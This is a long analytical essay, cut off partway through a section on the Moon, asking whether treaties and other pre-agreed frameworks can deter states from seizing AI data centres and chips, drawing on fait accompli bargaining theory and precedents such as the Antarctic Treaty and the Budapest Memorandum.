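# Can agreements made in advance stop a powerful state from seizing AI compute?

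## What would it mean to seize AI compute?

Modern AI models run on specialised processors called AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100. Companies install these chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres and wire them together to work on a single task. They use them first to train a model and then to run it for customers. "Compute" usually refers to this processing capacity and to the chips that supply it. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can perform twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two. They measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, each of which is one FLOP.

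Governments treat compute as a strategic resource, partly because it is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, points out that know-how is hard to contain, while compute is physical and comes from a narrow supply chain, so policy can target it. Egan writes about export policy, but being physical also makes compute easier to seize than an algorithm, because a state can put soldiers, police or a government-appointed manager into the building that houses it.

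Seizure means taking physical or legal control of a resource without the consent of those entitled to it, either to use it or to deny it to them. Whether states can prevent that by agreeing on rules beforehand depends a good deal on what the seizer would get.

### What comes with the building

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists specialised chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights as the high-value assets inside an advanced site. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. A site also contains a great deal of heavy equipment. At the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, of which chips accounted for about 11.8 and cooling, networks and other equipment for the rest, according to La Nación's *Estos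 son los países que más albergan centros de datos*, a newspaper summary of Stanford University's AI Index.

A state that seizes a data centre unopposed gets most of what the owner paid for, but it still has to get the chips working. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites Bank of America research that puts IT equipment, mainly chips, at about 80% of the capital cost of a current data centre.

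A data center's electricity usually comes from outside the site. A government that takes over a site on its own soil normally has authority over the grid as well, whereas an invader must also hold the power lines and power stations. Even a private power supply may be located off-site. Jacobs reports in *A new map reveals the true scale* that the builders of Colossus 2, a very large site near Memphis, Tennessee, put gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi to start it up, so seizing only the Memphis buildings would not have given someone control of the turbines.

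Cooling equipment mostly comes with the site, but it stands in the open, around the buildings or on their roofs. According to Brookings, losing cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Spare parts are slow to arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that manufacturers build large transformers to order, and that buyers in North America now wait more than two years on average and sometimes as long as five. Fighting over a site could therefore leave whoever takes it with billions of dollars' worth of chips that they can't run.

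The company that trained a model will normally keep copies of the weights elsewhere, so losing the site does not mean losing the model. With enough warning, it can also wipe the local copy. If the seizer does get the weights, it has a working model that stops improving. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country hosting ordinary foreign-owned data centres does not automatically control the models that companies train there, and that a model on a local server falls behind without continued access to its provider. How much that matters depends on the seizer's plans. The lack of updates will be a problem for a ministry that wants a good chatbot for the next ten years, but may not be for a military that wants six months of code-breaking.

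People and outside connections are the easiest things to withhold. Engineers can leave or refuse to work. The owner can close its accounts, software repositories and support lines, and suppliers can stop sending replacement parts. Cutting the outside links would mainly hurt a seizer who wanted to provide AI services to distant users. The cables inside the building would remain, so the chips could still work together on a training run.

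### Taking, destroying and cutting off

Seizure differs from two other ways of depriving someone of compute, which are destroying it and cutting off access to it. When Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, Amazon lost capacity that Iran did not gain. Access was cut off in June 2026, after the US Department of Commerce sent the AI company Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to its newest model, Claude Fable 5. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the model went live on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday. Users lost the service even though no official had touched a chip or entered a data centre.

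How much an agreement can achieve depends on why a state seizes compute. Withholding engineers, updates and spare parts makes the seized compute less useful, so it works against a state that wants to use it. It does very little against a state that takes a site only to keep it from a rival, because an idle data centre serves that purpose too.

### Four cases

Seizure of compute could come about in at least four ways. The examples are hypothetical.

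1. **A host state takes a foreign-owned site.** The host state is the one on whose territory the data centre stands. Example: the United Arab Emirates takes over OpenAI's Stargate UAE data centre.
2. **Another state takes a site by force.** Example: Iranian troops land and occupy a data centre in the Gulf, where so far Iran has sent only drones.
3. **A treaty party expels the inspectors and keeps the monitored chips.** Example: China or the United States signs an agreement to limit AI training, later sends the inspectors home, and puts the chips to forbidden use.
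4. **A government takes over compute in its own country.** Example: Washington takes Colossus 2 from its owner, SpaceX.

Only an invader has to cross a border. In the other cases, the seizing government already polices the territory, and it takes away someone else's right to be there or to decide what the machines do. When a host state takes a foreign site, the injured party is a company backed by its home state, where it is based, and that state may be strong. When a government takes over domestic compute, the owner can turn only to its own country's courts and legislature.

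No such treaty exists, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the existing proposals and describe a regime they regard as technically sufficient. Under this regime, every AI chip sits in a monitored facility. Inspectors have continuous physical access and rerun declared workloads to check the declarations. Tamper-proof cameras watch the halls, and instruments measure power use and network traffic. Where these measures don't give enough assurance, the operator powers the hardware down and inspectors verify that it stays off. As a last resort, the whole facility shuts down, which is simple because one switch can cut the power to every chip in it.

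That last resort assumes that whoever controls the switch still obeys the treaty. A government that has expelled the inspectors controls the switch, along with working chips already gathered in large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility and set aside friction over sovereignty. That is a reasonable limit on scope, but it leaves out the step that seizure depends on.

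In all four cases, the seizer gains territory-like control, meaning a lasting, exclusive physical hold over a site or resource, with or without a claim of sovereignty. A raiding party that takes the chips and leaves does not have this control, because it keeps no lasting hold on the site. A host government that runs a data centre alongside foreign engineers or inspectors also lacks it, because its hold is not exclusive.

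A pre-agreed framework is a set of rules that the parties accept before any dispute over control arises. A treaty can forbid seizure, and a jurisdiction clause can settle whose law and courts govern a site. Inspections let outsiders detect a violation early. Joint administration, in which two or more states or a body they share manage one site, is meant to keep any of them from having sole possession. Promised penalties give a state more to lose by violating the rules, and locks on the chips could make them less useful to whoever seizes them. Most serious proposals combine several of these measures, and one can work while another fails. For example, inspections under a treaty may reveal a violation promptly, but nobody may be willing to punish it.

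### Where the compute stands

Most of the world's compute is in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were there in May 2025. They put China's share for 2025 at 14% and the European Union's at under 5%. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that such data set a lower bound for China, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little.

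A newer estimate is based on customs and production records. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 72% of compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% everywhere else. The concentration seems to be increasing. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investors' newsletter and so a source to use with some care, cites Epoch figures showing that the United States received 60 to 63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

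The largest single sites follow the same pattern, with one exception. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* gives this ranking from Epoch's data:

| Site | Location | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | 1.1 million |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Fayetteville, Georgia | 769,000 |
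| Google Pryor (North) | Pryor, Oklahoma | 637,000 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 584,000 |

The Malaysian site has seven times as much compute as Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The Horinger centre is one of China's biggest, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

No single data centre holds a decisive share of the world's AI compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch's finding that some 60 very large sites, running or under construction in July 2026, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of around 44 million, of which Colossus 2 would be about 2.5%. An invader who captured the largest data centre on Earth would still have a small fraction of what the United States has. If the US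 government took over all the compute on American soil, it would have most of the world's supply. The domestic case is therefore the largest of the four by volume, though writing on data centre security tends to focus on sites abroad.

However, the location of AI compute does not determine who controls it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and companies build outside their home countries. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) distinguishes where companies are based from where they operate. Swiss-based companies occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one; Vietnamese companies occupy one position, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. The report stresses that neither connection by itself establishes government control.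 A state also has less reason to seize compute if it can rent what it needs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches its estimate of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents only by including chips that Chinese users access remotely in other countries, and it presents the figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

### How compute differs from land

Much of the research on seizure concerns territory. Like territory, a data centre has a fixed location, but it differs in ways that change what a state could expect to gain or lose by seizing it.

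Seized AI compute would lose its value much faster than seized land. Operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and a seized site's share of the world's compute would shrink long before the hardware wore out. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the more recent growth in quarterly sales at about 2.5 times a year. If the world's stock grew at the slower of these rates and the seizer got no new chips, a site with 2.5% of the world's compute on the day of the seizure would have 1% after one year and 0.4% after two.

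Chips can also be moved. Brookings notes that processors such as the H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while others, like the much larger Cerebras WSE-3, are harder to steal. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. An owner with enough warning might evacuate the most valuable racks, but portability helps the seizer more. An occupier who returns a data centre may already have installed its chips elsewhere and copied the model weights. Reversing a seizure is therefore harder than recovering the land, and an agreement that promises only to restore the site offers the owner little.

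AI compute depends on a handful of suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines for the most advanced production. A state that seized compute, unlike one that seized land, would still depend on these foreign suppliers. If they and their governments refused to deal with it, it would get no chips beyond those it captured.

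The victim would also have to wait for replacement chips. The think tank CNAS (2026) writes that American AI companies already cannot get enough of them. This scarcity makes a cluster more valuable when it is captured, but the cluster then loses value each month as compute grows elsewhere. Seizure therefore better suits a state that needs the chips for only a few months, to finish a single training run or to run stolen weights during a crisis, because it could do so before ageing or an embargo made much difference. It would be a poor investment for a state that hoped to rely on the captured compute for a decade.

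## Why take something by surprise instead of bargaining for it?

States have long seized land, and research on how they do it is the closest thing to evidence about how a state might seize compute. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman explains the options using the example of an armed robber who meets a rich man holding his wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over (coercion), or snatch the wallet and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back (a fait accompli).

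Iraq used brute force in 1990 when it overran all of Kuwait. Germany used coercion in 1938 when it obtained the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia by threatening war. Russia used a fait accompli in 2014 when it occupied Crimea, betting that neither Ukraine nor NATO would attack to recover it.

The victim of a fait accompli still has its army, so the method only makes sense for a limited gain that the victim might rather lose than fight over. Unlike coercion, it doesn't require anyone to believe a threat beforehand. Credible threats become useful later, when the taker wants to keep what it took. Surprise often helps, because a victim that sees the move coming can put soldiers in the way.

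### How states have taken land

*By fait accompli, not coercion* (Altman, 2017) finds that between 1918 and 2016, states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times, while only thirteen publicly declared threats led a state to give up territory.

Altman sorts the cases mainly by what the taker tried to take. An attempt to conquer an entire state counts as brute force, and an attempt to conquer a small part of one counts as a land grab, and so as a fait accompli. A transfer of land under threat counts as coercion. This avoids guessing what leaders were thinking, but the thirteen cessions leave out any that followed a private threat, and any that a weak state made because it could see what was coming. The comparison also doesn't measure success rates, which would require knowing how many threats and how many grabs failed. It supports the narrower claim that when states have gained pieces of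 a neighbour's land, they have usually seized them rather than obtained them through threats.

Altman's new book, *Taking Territory*, draws on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to a Dartmouth College notice, the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). That total includes large invasions as well as small grabs, so it is not an update of the 112. Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Now they more often seize a small area first and then try to avoid a war. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that states increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where a grab is less likely to provoke a war. He concludes that states have become wary of starting wars, not of taking land, which is one side of a dispute over how much the norm against conquest has achieved.

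The danger of a grab depends on the target. In his 2018 talk, Altman counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918, or 28 if repeats count once. Only one led to war, when Argentina took the Falklands in 1982 and Britain sent a fleet to take them back. No third party fired a shot to defend the victim in any of these cases. That is discouraging for any agreement that relies on outsiders to enforce it, although few outsiders had much reason to fight over a remote island.

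Islands are probably among the safer targets. In that December 2018 talk, Altman counted two occasions when nuclear powers had fought each other, China and the Soviet Union in 1969 and India and Pakistan in 1999, and he cited both as reasons to worry about the fait accompli. *Taking Territory* traces many wars since 1945 to land grabs whose planners had misjudged the response.

### Why a grab can work when a threat fails

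War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting would. Theorists of war have long asked why states fail to agree on one. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) starts from three answers that James Fearon gave in 1995. Each side may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and have reason to bluff. The object may be impossible to divide. Or the sides may be unable to commit to a deal, because nobody can stop one of them from breaking it later.

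Powell argues that the problem with indivisible objects is really a commitment problem. Two states that can't split a holy site could draw lots for it, with the odds set to match each side's chance of winning a war. Both would do better than by fighting, since they'd face the same chances without the destruction. But the loser might then fight anyway. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, in which arbitration saves both parties the cost of a trial but does little good if the loser can still go to court. A pre-agreed framework for compute has the same weakness, so getting a state to keep to fair terms may be harder than drafting them.

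An example with invented numbers shows how a grab differs from a threat. Two states, A and B, share a resource worth 100, and each holds half. In a war for all of it, A would win with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 15. War is therefore worth 60 − 15 = 45 to A and 40 − 15 = 25 to B, so both prefer the 50 they already have.

A can't get more by threatening war. If it demands 70, B can work out that A is bluffing, because attacking would leave A with 45, which is less than it has now. But if A takes another 25 overnight, B is left with 25. A war to recover the loss is also worth 25 to B, so B gains nothing by fighting. B will tolerate A holding anything up to 75.

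A grab changes who would have to start the war. To carry out a threat, A must start a war it would regret, whereas after a grab that choice falls to B, which would also regret starting one. In the simplest model Powell describes, B makes concessions only to a state that would rather fight than live with the status quo. A is not such a state, so B would offer it nothing. *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (Tarar 2016) treats the grab as a separate move in crisis bargaining, as the example requires.

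A stands to gain 25, so a penalty will deter A only if the expected loss is more than 25. If A thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone will impose the penalty, the penalty must be more than 50.

### When the prize makes the taker stronger

So far the prize has been valuable but hasn't helped A win wars. Powell gives Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war as examples of prizes that do help. A state that gives up such a place is weaker in the next dispute and may have to give up more. Suppose now that seizing more of the resource raises A's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.8.

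| | Seizure leaves A's odds unchanged | Seizure raises A's odds |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning a war | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Value of war to A | 45 | 65 |
| Value of war to B | 25 | 5 |
| Most that B will let A hold | 75 | 95 |
| A's possible gain | 25 | 45 |
| Penalty needed if A thinks it certain | over 25 | over 45 |
| Penalty needed if A thinks it an even chance | over 50 | over 90 |

A's possible gain almost doubles, and so does the penalty needed to deter A. If there is a 50% chance of enforcement, the penalty must now be nearly as large as the value of the whole resource.

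The old agreement also stops working. At first, A preferred its 50 to a war worth 45, so the equal split needed no enforcement to prevent an attack. Afterwards, war is worth 65 to A, so A would rather fight than go back to 50. B can't restore the old terms just by reopening talks, even if both sides once thought them fair.

These figures assume that A's odds have already risen by the time B responds. If B can act sooner, it will prefer to fight at once, because war is still worth 25 to it and waiting will leave it with 5. War at that stage is worth only 45 to A, so A does better to leave the resource alone if it expects B to respond in time. This is the most important reason for surprise, and it is why breakout time matters so much in the design of inspections.

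Powell gives a general condition under which bargaining breaks down. The surplus from peace is everything there is to divide minus what each side could secure by fighting. If power is about to shift by more than this surplus, the declining side will fight now, because the rising side can't credibly promise it enough later. In the example, the surplus is 100 − 45 − 25 = 30. If A's odds were about to rise by more than 30 points, to above 0.9, war would soon be worth more than 75 to A, and A would have reason to break any promise to leave B with 25. B would therefore attack first, assuming that both sides care about the future almost as much as the present.

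A rise to 0.8 is a shift of only 20, so a deal is still possible. A could promise to leave B with 35 and would have no reason to go to war for more. But A would still be tempted to grab more, since B tolerates any grab up to 95. An agreement that added even a moderate penalty for grabbing could make a real difference.

An advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. As Powell explains, a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to attack first. If striking first raised a state's chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points in the example, and being struck first lowered it by as much, no division would satisfy both sides. Two states that share a building could face this problem if the first to lock the other out could keep it.

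### Moves that the victim can't see

B needs to know what A is doing to respond in time. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies states that choose to build up their power, rather than growing stronger as their economies grow. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack before the investment pays off, and that threat is enough to deter the investment. If the investment is hidden, a state may be tempted to complete it and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rival knows this and may strike on suspicion.

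Using the same invented numbers, suppose B fears that A is about to make the seizure that raises A's odds to 0.8, but can't confirm it. Attacking now is worth 25 to B. Waiting is worth 50 if the suspicion is wrong and 5 if it is right, so attacking becomes the better choice once B puts the probability of a seizure above about 56%. In up to 44 cases out of 100, B would then be attacking a state that had planned nothing. A state with no plans to seize anything therefore has its own reason to let inspectors in.

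Better information doesn't always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler, because it concluded that it could not come to terms with him. Inspectors who report a violation might likewise start a war that would otherwise have come later. That may be better than losing without a fight, but governments should understand the risk before they sign an agreement.

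### Small slices and tripwires

A careful state can also avoid provoking a war by taking what it wants a little at a time, which strategists call salami tactics. In the example, suppose A takes a slice worth 10. B would lose 15 in a war, so fighting for that slice alone would leave it worse off even if it were certain to win. Five slices later, B has nothing. B can prevent this only by treating the first slice as the start of a series, which is hard to justify to voters when that slice is an uninhabited rock.

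Fearon modelled a version of this in 1996. As Powell recounts it, one state repeatedly demands territory from another, and each gain makes the taker stronger for the next demand. As long as each gain adds only a little to the taker's strength, the two never fight, even though the victim's chances in a war get worse with each concession. The taker sizes each demand so that the victim is indifferent between giving way and going to war.

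The process can end in war when one slice, such as a mountain pass or a river crossing, sharply raises the taker's chance of winning. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump can cause a war if the sides are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on the model's treating losses from fighting as negligible next to a very long future. If war instead destroys a fixed share of everything the two sides will ever divide, the jump has to be much larger. If that share is a fifth, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. Most slices don't matter that much, so a patient taker can often take a lot without causing a war.

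Demands that the taker stop have a poor record against this sort of advance. In January 2017, Rex Tillerson, soon to be US Secretary of State, said China's land reclamation in the Spratly Islands must stop. Altman thinks such talk puts too much weight on coercion, and suggests asking which side has the better unilateral move. For example, if China seized the largest of the Senkaku Islands, Japan could occupy the smaller ones that were still empty, rather than attack the Chinese troops or merely protest.

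He thinks tripwires often deter grabs better. A tripwire is a force too small to hold a position, but an attacker would have to kill its soldiers to take that position. The government that sent them would then find it very hard not to respond. His precedent is West Berlin during the Cold War, where the Western garrisons could not have stopped a Soviet army.

In the example, suppose B would lose another 20, through domestic anger and damage to its reputation, if it gave way after such an attack. B would then tolerate A holding at most 55 instead of 75, and A's gain would fall from 25 to 5. If the seizure raised A's odds to 0.8, B would tolerate 75 rather than 95, so the tripwire would only cancel the effect of the shift in power.

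Altman is nevertheless cautious about tripwires. Sending the troops can itself be a provocation. Allied soldiers may not be enough to deter a strong state, and using American soldiers instead may not be worth the danger. He also warns that a country can be safe from invasion but still vulnerable to small grabs, and that a clear public promise to respond won't necessarily prevent them.

Any such protection also has to last. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell's general point is that a state may attack a rival it could have deterred, if deterring it forever costs more than removing the threat. An agreement on compute that cut the cost of watching and guarding would therefore do some good even if both sides remained just as suspicious.

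### How far this carries over to compute

We can learn very little about how often states will seize data centres by counting past land grabs. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, notes that most faits accomplis have involved small islands or rugged, thinly populated land, and that they cluster around old territorial disputes. A large data centre is an expensive new building, usually on undisputed territory.

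The motives for seizing compute and land may also differ. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) argues that the material value of disputed land mostly can't explain the land grabs made since 1945. States often seize land to be seen seizing it, and the impulse often comes from officers who want to advance their careers. Compute is attractive mainly because it is useful. That could make seizure more likely than the record for barren islands suggests, but it also makes the seizer easier to hurt, since others can make what it has taken less useful. A government that raided a foreign AI company mainly for show would care much less about losing that usefulness.

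Those motives also make it harder to calculate whether a penalty will deter a state. In one of Powell's models, the faction in power chooses a war that is bad for the country because winning would help the faction stay in office. A country may lose 50 from a sanction while its president loses very little, or even gains support from voters.

The argument about who has to start the war does apply to compute, and it fits a host state best. A government that seizes a foreign-owned site on its own soil meets no garrison. It can send police and an official with a decree, and probably nobody will be shot. The home state must then decide whether to escalate. If a war would cost it more than 40 in the example, fighting would leave it worse off than losing everything, so it would tolerate the loss. That seems close to the truth for most data centres, so deterrence would have to come from penalties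 short of war. An invader, by contrast, has to begin by attacking another country's territory, and the host may fight back without first weighing what the chips are worth.

Foreign engineers and inspectors would make poor tripwires. Soldiers work as a tripwire because an attacker can't get past them without bloodshed, but a host state can simply cancel an inspector's visa and deport her. Her expulsion would still raise the alarm, but it would not by itself make her government much more willing to fight.

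A single site would also do little to change the balance of power. Even the largest holds only about 2.5% of the world's AI compute, so capturing it is unlikely to raise a state's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.8. The left-hand column of the table therefore usually fits a stolen data centre better. The right-hand column fits a treaty party that expels the inspectors and keeps a whole country's chips, but only if advanced AI gives a large military advantage, which nobody knows yet.

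A seized mountain pass helps its new owner on the first day, but seized chips must first complete a training run, unless the seizer also captured model weights it can use immediately. This delay gives others time to respond while their position is still strong.

Because compute ages rapidly, a captured site might have only 40% of its original share of the world's compute after a year. Suppose the resource in the example falls in value from 100 to 40 while the cost of war stays the same. War is then worth 16 − 15 = 1 to B, so B will tolerate A holding 39 of the 40. A's possible gain has fallen from 25 to 19, which makes a given penalty more effective. But if B waits that year to see whether sanctions work, its threat to fight almost disappears.

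Altman advises governments facing a fait accompli to concentrate on deterring or reversing it rather than on defending every position. Reversal works better for islands than for compute, because retaking a building doesn't recover model weights that have been copied or chips that have been moved. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, observes that wars are increasingly faits accomplis whose results other states often don't accept as legal. Refusing to recognise a seizure would also do less for compute than for territory. Disputed title can trouble the holder of a province for decades, but a ministry running captured chips for its own purposes doesn't need anyone to recognise its ownership.

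Compute is easier to bargain over than land in one respect, because an owner can rent out part of a data centre for a few hours and end the arrangement if the customer misbehaves. If A already rented compute worth 15 to it and would lose that access by seizing the site, taking another 25 would leave it only 10 better off. A modest penalty could then deter A, as long as it believed that the owner would cut it off and that no other supplier would rent to it.

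## How well have treaties against taking territory and resources held?

Almost every state has agreed not to take territory by force. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars members from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state, though the Charter never defines territorial integrity, according to *Territorial integrity*, the UN Watercourses Convention's legal guide. Scholars disagree about whether this general rule has restrained strong states. If it has, a narrower rule for data centres might restrain them too.

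### What happened to conquest after 1945

Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, argues that forcible border changes declined markedly in the second half of the twentieth century because states came to accept that nobody should redraw borders by force. In his data, about 80% of territorial wars before 1945 ended with territory changing hands, compared with about 30% afterwards. In his view, Western democracies came out of two world wars convinced that territorial wars were wrong and dangerous, and they had the power to press this view on others. Many newly independent states also benefited from the rule because they couldn't have defended their borders alone.

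In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman uses a fuller list of attempted conquests, including many that never led to war and that a list of wars can miss. Russia's takeover of Crimea in 2014, for instance, killed only a handful of people. Altman finds that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take part of a state remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised.

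The two accounts lead to different predictions about small seizures. A norm against taking territory should have reduced them as well as large ones, but governments that merely feared war would keep taking places that nobody was likely to fight for. Altman finds that seizures of such places have not declined. He therefore treats the change in conquest as a result of the decline of war, not its cause.

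This counts against Zacher's claim but doesn't refute it. One reason to fear starting a war is that other states may punish the aggressor, and they may do so partly because they believe in the norm. In that case, the norm would protect large territories, whose seizure is too serious to ignore, but do little for small ones.

Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, lists globalisation, the spread of democracy, foreign investment and regional treaties as other explanations for this restraint. O'Mahoney credits a broader belief that war itself is illegitimate, which would also explain why states now rarely declare war or sign peace treaties. In *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, Goettlich (2025) challenges the idea that restraint began after 1945, pointing to examples of non-conquest among nineteenth-century imperial powers.

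Treaties that commit their members to respect borders have a mixed record. They seem to be associated with more low-level territorial conflict but less of the most intense kind. That fits Altman's view that states avoid wars but still take land, although states with unsettled borders may also be the most likely to sign such treaties.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the kind of conquest that both sides of the debate thought had become rare. In *The Return of Conquest?*, published that year, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal argued that the invasion was the most severe test of the norm against conquest since the Second World War, but that sanctions and international courts could still defend the norm. By March 2025, the essay excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) described the norm as crumbling. It warned that other powers would be tempted to seize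 territory if Russia kept Ukrainian land, especially if other states recognised the transfer.

Altman's finding is the more worrying of the two for compute, because a data centre covers little ground, houses nobody and usually has private guards instead of soldiers. The norm also restrains only invaders. When a host state takes over a foreign company's site, the same respect for sovereignty that protects the host from invasion makes it harder for the company's home state to intervene.

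Besides general rules, states have made agreements about particular places, including Antarctica, Ukraine, the Moon and Greenland. For each, it helps to know what the parties agreed to, who could check compliance, what a violator stood to gain and what happened.

### Antarctica

By the 1950s, seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952, Argentine sailors at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that was trying to land. The Soviet Union and the United States made no claims and did not recognise anyone else's.

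Twelve governments agreed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) in Washington, and it entered into force in June 1961. Article I reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers may support scientific work. Article IV freezes the dispute over ownership. States keep their existing claims but may not enlarge them or make new ones, and nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support its title. The United States and Russia still maintain what Arctic Portal, an information site on the polar regions, calls a "basis of claim".

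Compliance with the Antarctic Treaty is unusually easy to check. Article VII, in the official text published by the United Nations, lets each state with a vote at the treaty's regular meetings appoint its own nationals as observers. They can go anywhere in Antarctica at any time, and every station and all its equipment must be open to them. Governments have used this right dozens of times, and American teams inspected Soviet stations during the Cold War. However, the treaty has no police force, and a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if all the states involved consent.

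In more than sixty years, no party to the Antarctic Treaty has tried to take another's station or territory by force, but a violator would have gained little. Antarctica is expensive to reach, it has no permanent population, and nobody has found a profitable way to mine it. Since 1998, a protocol to the treaty has also banned mining.

It is hard to tell whether the Antarctic Treaty or the ice has kept states from seizing territory in Antarctica, but an event just outside the treaty's boundary suggests that the treaty has helped. The treaty applies south of 60° South. In 1976 Argentina secretly built a base on Thule Island, a frozen and uninhabited British possession about 60 kilometres north of that line. Britain discovered the base within weeks and protested, but left it there until June 1982, when the Royal Navy removed it at the end of the Falklands War. Inside the treaty area, Argentine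 and British stations have stood near each other for decades without either country trying to evict the other, even during that war.

Thule was as cold and as poor as the land further south, so low value can't fully explain why states held back there. A base on Thule could strengthen Argentina's claim to the island, but Article IV prevented new bases south of the line from strengthening claims, which removed the main reason to seize land there. The comparison involves only one island, and Argentina wanted it partly because of the Falklands dispute, but the comparison suggests that a rule can work by making possession less valuable.

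The protection may weaken if Antarctica becomes more valuable. In 2024, a committee of the British Parliament heard evidence that Russian seismic surveys in the Weddell Sea looked like prospecting for oil. Russia describes such work as scientific research, which the treaty allows.

### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine security assurances when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. They promised to respect its existing borders, not to use force or economic coercion against it, and to consult if anyone raised a question about these commitments. They also agreed to seek help from the UN Security Council, but only if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons.

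No signatory had to defend Ukraine or punish a violator. American negotiators insisted on "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" might have implied a military commitment like the one to NATO allies. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that normally means "guarantees", which helps explain why many Ukrainians thought they had received a stronger commitment.

The exchange was also uneven because Ukraine had sent its last warheads to Russia by June 1996 and couldn't get them back, whereas Russia had to keep its promises indefinitely. This is a clear case of Powell's commitment problem, since Ukraine had nothing left to withhold when Russia later had reason to break the deal. However, Ukraine gave up less than the number of warheads suggests, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Making the weapons usable would have taken Ukraine time and money, and might have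 led to a confrontation with both Russia and the United States.

Before 2014, Russia already had much of what it needed in Crimea. It leased the naval base at Sevastopol, under a 2010 agreement that extended the lease to 2042, and could keep up to 25,000 troops on the peninsula. In February 2014 it used some of those troops, with reinforcements, to seize Crimea, and in March it declared the territory annexed. Russia now had permanent control instead of a lease that a future Ukrainian government might have ended. It also stopped paying rent and gained a region of about two million people.

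Inspectors could have added little, because the seizure was reported around the world as it happened. Ukraine asked for the consultations the memorandum provides for. American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris on 5 March 2014, but Russia refused to take part. The Security Council could not act because Russia had a veto. President Putin suggested that the change of government in Kyiv might have created a new state, to which Russia had made no commitments.

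Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014 and much heavier ones after February 2022, when they also began supplying Ukraine with weapons on a large scale. The Budapest Memorandum required none of this. Governments decided how to respond only after each attack, so Russia had to guess the penalty in advance. The mild reaction in 2014 may have led it to guess too low in 2022.

### The Moon

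More than a hundred states have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II forbids national appropriation of the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Article I gives every state free access to all areas of these bodies. The United States respected the rule against appropriation when its astronauts planted a flag on the Moon in 1969, and Congress passed a law that year stating that such flags were not a claim to territory.

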